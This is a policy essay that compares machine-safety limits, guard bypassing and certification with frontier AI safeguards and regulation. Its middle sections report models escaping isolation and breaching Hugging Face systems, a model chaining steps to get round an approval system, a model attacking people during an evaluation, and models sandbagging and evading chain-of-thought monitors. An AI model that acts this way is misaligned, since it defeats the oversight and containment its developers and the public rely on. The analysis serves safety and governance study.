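Training computation, like the power rating of a robot's motor, is easy to find out but only loosely related to harm. Power is force multiplied by speed, so an 80-watt motor can push with 160 newtons at half a metre per second, or with 800 newtons at a tenth of a metre per second. ISO replaced its early 80-watt limit with force limits for each part of the body. Even a robot with built-in force limits is not safe "out of the box", in RIA's words, because someone may put a knife in its gripper.

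The motor's rating is in one respect a better guide than training computation, because it limits how much energy the motor can supply each second until someone fits a different motor. Training computation doesn't limit a model's abilities in this way, since they can grow after training through better tools or more attempts.

Still, a factory might reasonably use motor power to decide which robots to test first. Ansari, like the Frontier Model Forum, accepts computation as a first filter for AI models. European law comes close to this, because a developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train can contest the presumption of systemic risk with evidence about what the model can do, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. That evidence has to come from capability evaluations, so counting operations only postpones the problem of measuring capability.

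### What a safety margin would require

Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that machine safety also relies on uncertain numbers. The robot limits rest partly on a small pain study, and DGUV describes the force limits only as "sufficiently conservative". Engineers use the limits anyway and leave room for error. If a measuring device could be wrong by 5 per cent, a reading of 130 newtons is safely under the 140-newton limit for a clamped hand, but with a reading of 135 the true force could be over it.

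AI developers can also leave room for error. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires safety margins in decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. The code also requires testing methods that minimise sandbagging. Anthropic set a margin without a number when it required a model to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold. It had earlier tried a numerical margin, based on a sixfold scaling, but that failed.

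A numerical margin might work like this. A developer decides that a model is dangerous if it can complete half the tasks in a certain set. The model completes 20 of 100. The developer then adds an allowance for each thing that could make the true danger higher:

- 8 percentage points for luck in the choice of tasks.
- 15 points for better tools and prompts than the testers had.
- 10 points for improvements before the next test.

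The total is 53 per cent, so the model needs the stronger safeguards even though its score was well under half the threshold. Simply adding the errors is cautious, because they are unlikely to all be at their largest at once.

The 8 points come from ordinary statistics, but the other allowances need separate evidence. The developer could retest last year's model with this year's tools to see how much its score rises, and estimate future improvement from the scores of earlier models. A sudden jump in ability would make both estimates wrong.

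The measurement also needs an allowance for sandbagging. Testers could run the same tasks with and without signs that the model is being tested, or tell it different things about the consequences of a high score, and use any difference in scores to estimate how much it holds back. But they can remove only the signs they know about. The review of evaluation awareness also reports that researchers found a Mythos model recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without showing this in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning is not enough to detect it.

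A margin also doesn't help if the threshold is in the wrong place. The Mainz researchers could ask volunteers when the pressure began to hurt. To learn whether a model that completes half the tasks is dangerous, someone would have to compare what novices can do with and without it. Anthropic's laboratory trial tried to do this, but the results were inconclusive. Developers would need quicker studies, or studies that produce a rule for estimating real-world help from test scores, and that rule would have to hold for the next model too.

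The test must also include tasks well above the threshold, since nobody can tell how far a model is from the threshold once it has passed every task. If the allowances grow too large, every new frontier model will count as over the threshold, and the score will no longer affect the decision.

Mowshowitz's request for a triggering number is the easiest of these requirements to meet. Before running a test, a developer can write down the score, even a rough one, that would trigger stronger safeguards.

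## Whether safeguards hold as the hazard grows

Even a perfect measurement of a hazard is useful only if the safeguards matched to it keep working. Fitting a stronger motor to a robot does not weaken the fence around it, though the fence may need rebuilding. A half-kilogram part thrown at 10 metres per second carries 25 joules of kinetic energy. At 20 metres per second it carries 100 joules, and may break a panel that would have stopped it at the lower speed. An engineer can calculate this in advance and fit a thicker panel. An AI model, unlike a motor, can look for gaps in its safeguards, so the same safeguard may become weaker as the model improves.

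### Guards that people disable

A different weakness of machine guards is that people disable them. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, studied this for the German accident insurers, whose association is now DGUV. They collected 940 questionnaires, about two-thirds from safety inspectors and specialists and the rest from other people on training courses. Respondents estimated that people had bypassed just under 37 per cent of protective devices, permanently or temporarily. Safety specialists employed by the companies estimated just under a third.

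These figures are estimates, but the study also has detailed records of 202 cases. According to a press release from the insurers, now on DGUV's website, most of the machines were recent, so old machinery was not to blame. Most also carried the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets European requirements. In some cases the supplier had explained how to disable the guard and provided the spanners.

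German insurers recorded nearly 677,000 non-fatal machine accidents at work between 1996 and 2000. About 60 per cent happened while the machine was moving as it should, not because a part or safety control had failed. A higher performance level, which makes controls fail less often, would have done little to prevent those accidents. The insurers did not record tampering, so nobody could count how many accidents involved a disabled guard.

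The newest German survey covered 839 people and ran from 2020 to 2022. Respondents estimated that people had bypassed safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, including 10 per cent on which the safeguards were permanently out of action, according to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. Most respondents thought the practice had declined. However, the new figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 37 per cent, because the earlier study asked about devices, mainly in metalworking, and the new one asked about machines in all sectors. In wood and metal companies the new figure was 39.6 per cent. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French summary of the survey, puts the resulting injuries at about 10,000 a year.

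People often bypass guards to save time. In the 2006 study, 43 per cent of the reasons respondents gave were faster work, time pressure or higher output. On the bench press described earlier, an operator who finishes a part every five seconds would make 5,760 parts in an eight-hour shift. A door that adds one second to each part would cut this to 4,800.

Some work is also impossible with the guard in place. In the newer survey, 63 per cent of respondents named fault clearance among the tasks for which people most often bypass safeguards, and just over half named set-up and repair. These jobs usually require someone to watch the machine closely while it moves. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, attributes most bypassing to flaws in the machine's protective design, which make the guards feel like harassment.

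People defeat less intrusive safeguards less often. About 45 per cent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as doors, compared with 15 per cent for protective devices such as light barriers. A growing hazard could therefore weaken a safeguard indirectly, because the designer of a more powerful machine may add a slower door or a second lock, which gives the operator more reason to disable the safeguard. The surveys do not compare strong machines with weak ones, so they do not show how large this effect is.

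Standards first required interlocks to be hard to bypass. EN 1088, the European forerunner of the interlock standard ISO 14119, required designers to prevent people from defeating an interlock by hand or with a readily available object such as a coin, a key or a piece of sheet metal. A draft amendment in 2005 added spare keys and common tools, such as screwdrivers and pliers, to the list. ISO 14119 also addresses the motive for bypassing, and DGUV notes that manufacturers and owners now have a duty to prevent incentives for it. One way is to provide a repair mode in which the machine moves slowly while the door is open.

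Where managers tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that it affected 33 per cent of machines, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere, and they were twice as likely to report an accident caused by it. This is only a correlation, and respondents who disapproved of their managers may have given higher estimates. Still, it suggests that even a well-designed guard depends on somebody wanting to keep it working.

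### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on cyberattack tasks with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

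Most of the activity came from a research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Misjudging the model's capability thus led directly to a missing safeguard. OpenAI told reporters that it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads" (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called closely monitoring agents' logs a basic part of the job.

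OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards because refusals would have hidden what the models could do, much as people in the German findings removed machine guards that got in the way of set-up and repair. Both had a legitimate purpose, and both meant relying more on the remaining protection. Slow movement compensates for the missing guards on a machine in repair mode, but a model in a cyber test has to use its full ability, so the isolation around it has to be stronger than usual.

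Axios reported in September that OpenAI, after testing the case again, said it believed the safeguards it used for released models at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, customers were safer than the incident suggests. But it also means that the isolation was not enough unless the model itself behaved with restraint, so it was not much like a safety fence, which is meant to work however the machine behaves.

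Anthropic had this problem as well as OpenAI. Its Claude Mythos 5 tried more than once to attack real people during AISI's July evaluation.

Greater ability can also defeat a safeguard that checks one action at a time. In a separate case, OpenAI found that a new model in internal use had worked around a restriction through a series of steps that could each look acceptable, though OpenAI would not have approved the outcome. The model's greater persistence was enough to cause this, without any weakening of the restriction. OpenAI concluded that a model that works effectively over long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system. It paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its monitoring to cover the whole sequence of actions.

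### Isolation and monitoring

OpenAI's approach, published in November, puts isolation first during research because the company does not think that alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) is yet reliable enough to prevent harm by itself. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three nested barriers. A sandbox restricts what the model can do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and an outer boundary cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet.

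Isolation is the closest of these safeguards to a fence, because it should hold whether or not the model behaves well. But it consists of software and settings, and a sufficiently skilled model may find flaws in them. It also has to end when OpenAI's staff start using the model for their ordinary jobs, which gives it access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in the risk, and from then on it relies more on alignment, filters and monitoring. Isolation therefore matters most in the laboratory, while the public relies more on safeguards that could weaken as the model changes.

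OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's inference takes roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the model uses to produce its output. The amount varies widely between tasks. When OpenAI announced the figure, it did not give the share of its total computing that it monitors. If it monitored all its inference, the monitors would take 20 of every 120 units of computation, or about 17 per cent of the total. If it monitored half, they would take 10 of every 110, or about 9 per cent.

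A fence costs the same however long the machine runs behind it, but the cost of monitoring grows with the amount of work the model does. The 20 per cent may also have to rise if a more capable model needs a more capable monitor. This creates an incentive similar to that of the slow door on the press, because a company short of computing power could save a good deal by monitoring only the work it considers most dangerous. OpenAI overlooked the model in July because it monitored this way.

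### How fast is fast enough?

Detecting a problem helps only if somebody can stop it in time. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) draws on the company's report about an agent in training that reached the internet on 20 September. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got online, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added new blocks in two independent layers.

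In November, OpenAI described a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* puts the delay at no more than 35 seconds from the decision to intervene. The system cuts off the model's output at the source, so it works even if a researcher has forgotten to build a stop function into a program. Output also stops if Control Room goes down. Well-designed machines use the same principle. For example, a brake that needs electricity to stay open clamps shut in a power cut. OpenAI is trying to remove the remaining delay.

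The 35 seconds start only when someone, or an automatic rule, decides to stop the model. In September, most of the time passed before that decision or while staff tried to make the stop work. OpenAI now has an automatic rule for the clearest case. If monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, the work stops while the system calls the security staff.

Machine designers have to compare how long a machine takes to stop with how quickly a person can reach it. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 60 centimetres in 0.3 seconds. If a press takes 0.3 seconds to stop, a light curtain has to be at least 60 centimetres away from it, or the hand will reach the press before it stops. A faster hand would require a longer distance or a faster stop.

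For an AI system, the equivalent of the hand's speed is how much the model can do before it stops. If the agents in July took 20,000 actions in 48 hours, the low end of "tens of thousands", they averaged about seven a minute, or about four in 35 seconds, 80 in 12 minutes and 1,000 in two and a half hours. OpenAI has since used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids flow. If each agent took one action a minute, together they would take about 5,800 in 35 seconds. Most actions are harmless, so these figures are only a guide to speed. But a stopping time short enough for one generation of models may be too long for the next, even if the switch works perfectly.

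### Astra: better behaved and harder to monitor

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra offer a rare comparison of two safeguards across two generations of models. One is the model's own training. OpenAI found that Astra respected security boundaries and the limits of its tasks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

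The other safeguard is monitoring the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts, because a model is easier to catch if it writes down its plan to cheat. Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote in its reasoning, and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test undetected. It could also get some sabotage tasks past OpenAI's internal monitors.

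OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the model's ability to evade monitors may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The evidence also comes largely from tests in which the company told Astra to hide, and the alignment tests suggest that Astra seldom does anything of the kind without such instructions.

Even so, more misbehaviour can go unnoticed even as the total falls. Suppose an older model seriously misbehaves 100 times in a million tasks and its monitor misses 5 per cent of those cases, or five. A newer model misbehaves only 50 times, but its monitor misses 20 per cent, or ten. When misbehaviour halves, the number of missed cases rises if the monitor's miss rate more than doubles. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to tell whether this happened with Astra. The halving may also overstate the improvement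 if the system that flagged misbehaviour relied on Astra's reasoning, which now reveals less.

Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The company had also begun to monitor all external use of Astra with tools, at significant cost. Pachocki has acknowledged that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's detectors of internal activity do not depend on the written reasoning in the same way, which makes them a sensible second layer, but investigators who later examine a case still use that reasoning.

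### Using strong models to build safeguards

The best counterargument is that capability can improve the safeguards too. Unlike a motor, which can't design its own fence, a model that is good at finding flaws can find them in the safeguards that contain it. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, and argues that this will let monitoring, alignment and security scale with capability.

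There is already some evidence that safeguards can hold as the hazard grows. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes how the company had its strongest models attack the boundaries around its training systems. The models found weaknesses in several of these boundaries, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training. Human testers might eventually have found the same weaknesses, but OpenAI can run the models again whenever the system changes.

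The developer has other advantages over a model that might try to escape. The developer designs the enclosure, can read all the code and can make repairs before training starts. It can also remove whatever the model does not need, which leaves less to attack. Defenders of the world's existing software have none of this freedom, which is one reason to expect laboratory containment to go better than cyber defence in general. OpenAI describes cyber defenders' present advantage as meaningful but "potentially temporary".

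Whether the testers' advantage lasts depends on how quickly they get better at finding flaws compared with the model. Suppose an enclosure has 20 flaws. The testers find and repair 90 per cent of them, leaving two, and the model inside has a 10 per cent chance of finding each of those. On average, it finds 0.2 ways out. A year later, better testers find and repair 95 per cent of the flaws in a similar enclosure, leaving one, but a better model has a 40 per cent chance of finding it. The average has doubled to 0.4, although the testers left half as many flaws. To bring it below 0.2, they would have had to find more than 97.5 per cent of the flaws.

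Testing an enclosure with a model similar to the one it will hold helps, because the model inside will probably miss the flaws that the tester missed. Shared blind spots are a weakness, however, in a filter that checks a similar model's answers. The advantage in testing shrinks when the model in training becomes more capable than the tester or gets many more attempts.

Developers must also be able to trust the tester. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, it could do this undetected, so a report of no flaws from such a model is weaker evidence than a list of flaws that staff can check and repair. Developers could plant flaws in the enclosure to check whether the tester is trying. If it missed flaws like those it had easily found elsewhere, they would know not to rely on the rest of its report.

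### Testing old and new together

A developer could measure whether its models or its safeguards are improving faster by keeping the old versions of both and testing every model against every set of safeguards. The percentages below are invented and show the share of test runs in which the model gets past the safeguards.

| | Last year's model | This year's model |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's safeguards | 2% | 12% |
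| This year's safeguards | 0.5% | 3% |

A company could truthfully announce that its new safeguards are four times as good as its old ones against both this year's model and last year's, and still be less safe than before. This would happen if this year's model got past the new safeguards in 3 per cent of runs, while last year's model had got past the old ones in 2 per cent. Testing the new safeguards only against old attacks would hide the problem. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks has this limitation because it was aimed at earlier models.

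To test monitoring, staff could ask each generation of models to carry out the same kinds of hidden sabotage and record how much the monitors catch. The comparison would be fair only if the monitors raised false alarms equally often and used the same share of computing power each time. A steady catch rate would be less reassuring if that share had risen from 20 to 60 per cent. For stopping, the useful measure is how much a model can do between the first breach and the stop, because a faster model can do more in the same number of seconds.

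Real incidents matter too, because no test covers everything. OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they cause harm, and any employee can propose disclosing one, according to 日本時事新聞. The July and September incidents give the optimists some support. The second was much smaller, and monitoring caught it within minutes, whereas nobody was monitoring the model responsible for most of the first. But the automatic stop failed, and two incidents are too few to establish a trend. A rise in reports could also mean that monitoring had improved.

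To interpret a longer series, researchers would need to know how many hours agents had worked and which safeguards were active, which had failed and which someone had deliberately switched off. The German insurers' accident statistics did not record whether anyone had deliberately switched off a safeguard, so the insurers had to ask 940 people to estimate how often it happened.

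## Who sets the limits and who checks them

A robot manufacturer that wanted a higher force limit for trapped hands would have to persuade an international committee, which may take ten years to act on good evidence. An AI developer can raise its own capability threshold in a week by publishing a new version of its policy, but it may be doing so because a competitor is about to release a stronger model.

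### How a machine limit gets legal force

European machinery law contains few numbers. It sets general requirements, for example that moving parts must not injure people who can touch them, and leaves most of the details to technical standards. Some of the research behind those standards comes from bodies that don't sell machines. German accident insurers commissioned the Mainz pain study, and Britain's safety regulator funded the study that criticised the draft robot limits.

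Committees of manufacturers, users, insurers and regulators turn the research into a standard. They aim for consensus, which for ISO means no sustained opposition on an important point, rather than unanimity. National standards bodies then vote. An international draft normally passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. No company can set the limits alone, but manufacturers have plenty of influence. The engineer who led the work on the 2016 robot limits, for example, works for a company that makes collaborative robots.

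A standard gains legal weight in Europe when the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal as a *harmonised standard*. Authorities then presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a *presumption of conformity*. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but must then show in some other way that its machine meets those requirements.

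For most machines, the manufacturer also does the first check. It assesses the risks, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. No outside body has to examine the machine before it goes on sale. Authorities can ask for the file for ten years afterwards, and they can order a dangerous machine off the market.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, lists types of machine that manufacturers can approve themselves only if they follow harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. The list includes hand-loaded presses for shaping cold metal, but only if their moving parts can travel more than 6 millimetres and faster than 30 millimetres per second. Checking therefore increases with the hazard, much as guarding does. For six other categories, the manufacturer always needs approval from a *notified body*, a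 testing organisation that a government has authorised and supervises.

### Safety functions that learn

Two of those six categories are new and concern machine learning. They cover safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and machines with such systems built in. Suppose a robot slows down when its cameras recognise a person nearby. If the recognition system keeps learning and people's safety depends on it, a notified body has to approve it, even if the manufacturer has followed every available standard. The rule is less clear for a neural network that is trained in the laboratory and never changes after the robot is sold.

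The rule applies to the part of the machine that protects people. If a conventional controller enforces the force limits, the rule does not require outside approval for a neural network that decides how the robot packs boxes. An equivalent rule for AI developers would start with the filters and monitors they build from AI models, and would require an outside laboratory to approve these before anyone relied on them.

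The regulation also requires that a self-learning machine's controls not make it act outside its defined task and space, and that people be able to correct it at any time. The machine must be able to record data about its safety decisions, which the manufacturer uses to show that the machine complies. A developer of general-purpose models could keep such records, but would struggle to meet the requirement to stay within a defined task because its models don't have one.

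### Laser pointers with the wrong label

Self-declaration depends on somebody checking later. Laser manufacturers classify their own products. In 2013, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported tests of 122 laser pointers that were labeled Class 3R or its American equivalent and that sellers described as suitable for classrooms. US rules allow such pointers to emit at most 5 milliwatts of visible light and less than 2 milliwatts of infrared.

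Nearly 90 per cent of the green pointers and about 44 per cent of the red ones broke the rules. About half of all the pointers emitted at least twice the permitted power at one or more wavelengths. The strongest reached 66.5 milliwatts, which would put it well into Class 3B. Many green pointers convert part of an infrared laser's light to green and need a filter to block the rest. NIST found that they often emitted too much infrared, which is especially dangerous because invisible light does not make people blink.

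The study shows that a label may be unreliable when a manufacturer can save money by leaving out a part and few people check. Findings about cheap pointers probably don't generalize well to industrial lasers, whose buyers are more likely to own measuring equipment.

NIST could do the study because the limit was public and the same for every manufacturer, and because anyone can buy a pointer and measure it. Frontier AI developers have no common limit, and outsiders can usually buy access only to the version of a model with its safeguards on. They cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, such as the one responsible for most of the Hugging Face break-in.

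### Fourteen years and five months

The main robot standard had no major revision between 2011 and 2025, while collaborative robots became a common product. ISO filled part of the gap in 2016 with its force and pressure limits, but it published them as a technical specification, which does not give manufacturers a presumption of conformity. Even in the 2025 edition, ISO kept the 2016 figures and left newer research for the next revision.

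Anthropic published at least four versions of its policy in under five months of 2026. Fast revision let the company clarify its threshold for AI research within weeks of publishing it, and admit that its biology tests no longer settled the question they were meant to settle. A committee working at ISO's pace would be too slow to address models while they were still in use.

The same speed lets a company relax a rule just as the rule becomes inconvenient. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security requirements in the month it first applied them, and OpenAI was still writing its requirements for a Critical model while it worked on Astra. Both companies may have made the right decision, but outsiders had little way to tell whether the changes fixed the rules or weakened them for convenience, because the people who made the changes also had a product to release.

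### If competitors act differently

Some companies state in their policies that the rules may depend on what other companies do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, under which the company would also press the US government to regulate. The current version still makes some commitments conditional on what competitors do.

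The argument for these clauses is serious. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a careful company's filters prevent little harm, and the company loses customers and influence by keeping them. But every company can reason this way, which is how risk creep happens. Suppose one unprotected model leads to ten serious attacks a year, and each additional unprotected model adds only one because most criminals already have what they need. If four more companies released unprotected models, each could call its own contribution small, but together they would add four attacks a year. OpenAI's conditions would slow this down, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

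A robot manufacturer doesn't need a competitor clause. If a competitor sells robots that break the rules, the manufacturer can complain to the authorities, who can take those robots off the market. Competitor clauses are also an argument for outside rules, because a company that would keep its safeguards if everyone else did has much to gain from a law that applies to everyone.

### California, New York and the European Union

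California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies in full to developers that train models above its compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have to publish and follow a safety framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk, and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They also have to publish a report with each new frontier model, send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers.

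The law thus makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company decide what to promise. A developer can be fined for breaking its framework, but not simply for having a weak one. This may encourage developers to write vague frameworks, since a precise promise is easier to break.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's model after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated. It gives developers less time to report an incident than California does and sets up an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

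The EU goes further with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which serves part of the purpose of a harmonised standard until one exists. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, although signing it does not give them a formal presumption of conformity. Signatories define their own levels of risk, but they must give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each covered model. They must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but the duties in the AI Act apply whether or not a developer signs.

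| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer, using criteria in the code |
| Outside evaluation | Developer must describe any it uses | Developer must describe any it uses | Required by the code, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
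| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, a $1 million fine would be less than an hour's revenue. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue.

### Voluntary audits and informal licences in Washington

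The United States has no federal law of this kind. In September 2026, six companies promised internal controls and independent audits in a White House accord. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce it. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He added that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models.

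The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, one purpose of the controls is to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. Board committees will "aim" to review compliance by 31 January as well. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

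An auditor's usefulness depends on what it can inspect and when. The French company PIP filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone for years while a German notified body regularly inspected its quality system. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. An AI auditor that read only a company's documents, or that tested models only on agreed dates, could miss as much.

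The government has also controlled releases without a law that spells out how. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary reviews, in which companies can give government evaluators up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the order expressly does not create a licensing system. Yet OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and opened it more widely after officials agreed in July. The Center for American Progress regards this as government approval in practice. The Commerce Department also put export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. LawAI says these amounted to an order to withdraw the model from the public, and concludes that Congress urgently needs to pass a proper framework.

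These interventions were stronger than anything in SB 53, but a developer could not have looked up the test in advance, unlike a press manufacturer, who can read the 6-millimetre rule before designing the press.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals before Congress as of 4 December 2026, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

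| Proposal | Who tests | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government sets the safety standards and can limit how fast capabilities grow |

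None of them would override stronger state laws. This is a change from 2025, when supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws tried to include it in a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The independent organisations in the FRONTIER Act would be rather like notified bodies. In the July version of the bill, which Rep. Trahan has since revised, a new Commerce official would license and oversee them (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026). The official would also have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, which is very short compared with what is usual in machine safety.

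The SAFE AI Act would come closest to taking the power to set limits away from developers, and it is the only proposal with sponsors from both parties. It would also make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. Hashim and colleagues think its biggest problem is how long it would take to come into effect. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. Models can advance considerably in that time, since OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5 18 months before December 2026.

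A legal check also needs enough people to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a framework that would require federal evaluators to test models before release but give them no power to block a release. Developers could go ahead if the tests were not finished by a deadline. If evaluators could test ten models by the deadline and companies submitted fifteen, five could be released untested. When a notified body has a backlog, the product waits until it has been checked. That protects the public better, but gives manufacturers a strong reason to complain about the backlog.

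### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants more outside control than his company's policy provides. In a November 2026 essay, he proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but the law would also make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

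David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit, often to keep out smaller competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford lawyers and evaluators that a new company can't. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be 10 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.5 per cent for one earning $10 billion.

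But not every part of the plan favours the largest companies. The waiting period would apply to whichever company had the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. Congress could also exempt small companies from the expensive duties, as California does with its revenue threshold, although a small company can still train a dangerous model. A rule proposed by the industry can still be a good one. Robot manufacturers help write the force limits, but other people also vote on them, which is a useful safeguard.

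### Developers' rules or outside rules

Developers know their models best and see new abilities first. They published safety policies more than two years before SB 53 took effect, and lawmakers borrowed much from those policies. Developers can also keep their rules up to date with the technology. In September, Duball reports, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress and the lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions of an earlier congressional task force on AI.

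Governments can also be poor judges. The Associated Press found that staff at the federal AI testing centre, an independent part of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). A politically controlled evaluator might be lenient with a favoured company or delay a rival. Machinery standards are less exposed to this risk because many countries vote on them.

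Supporters of outside rules point to the companies' record. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies told the Senate that the government should set binding standards and require independent audits. They argued that neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether companies kept their own commitments. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, compares self-regulation in AI to the failure to regulate social media, and wants independent monitors inside the companies. "No industry gets to police itself," Rep. Sara Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

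Machine manufacturers do most of the initial checking of their own compliance, so Jacobs overstates the point. But they work to limits they cannot change alone, and authorities can punish them for exceeding those limits. This is a stronger argument for outside rules than the claim that companies can never be trusted to test their own products. AI developers once accepted much of this argument. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that in 2023 OpenAI publicly called for licences for powerful models.

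Limits set from outside need not take 14 years to change. European machinery law keeps its general requirements fixed and leaves the figures to standards. An AI law could likewise fix the general requirements and have a technical body review the thresholds every few months. It could also let developers tighten their safeguards at once but require outside approval to loosen them. Under that rule, OpenAI could still have isolated Astra the day it became suspicious, but Anthropic would have needed approval to narrow its security requirements in May 2025.
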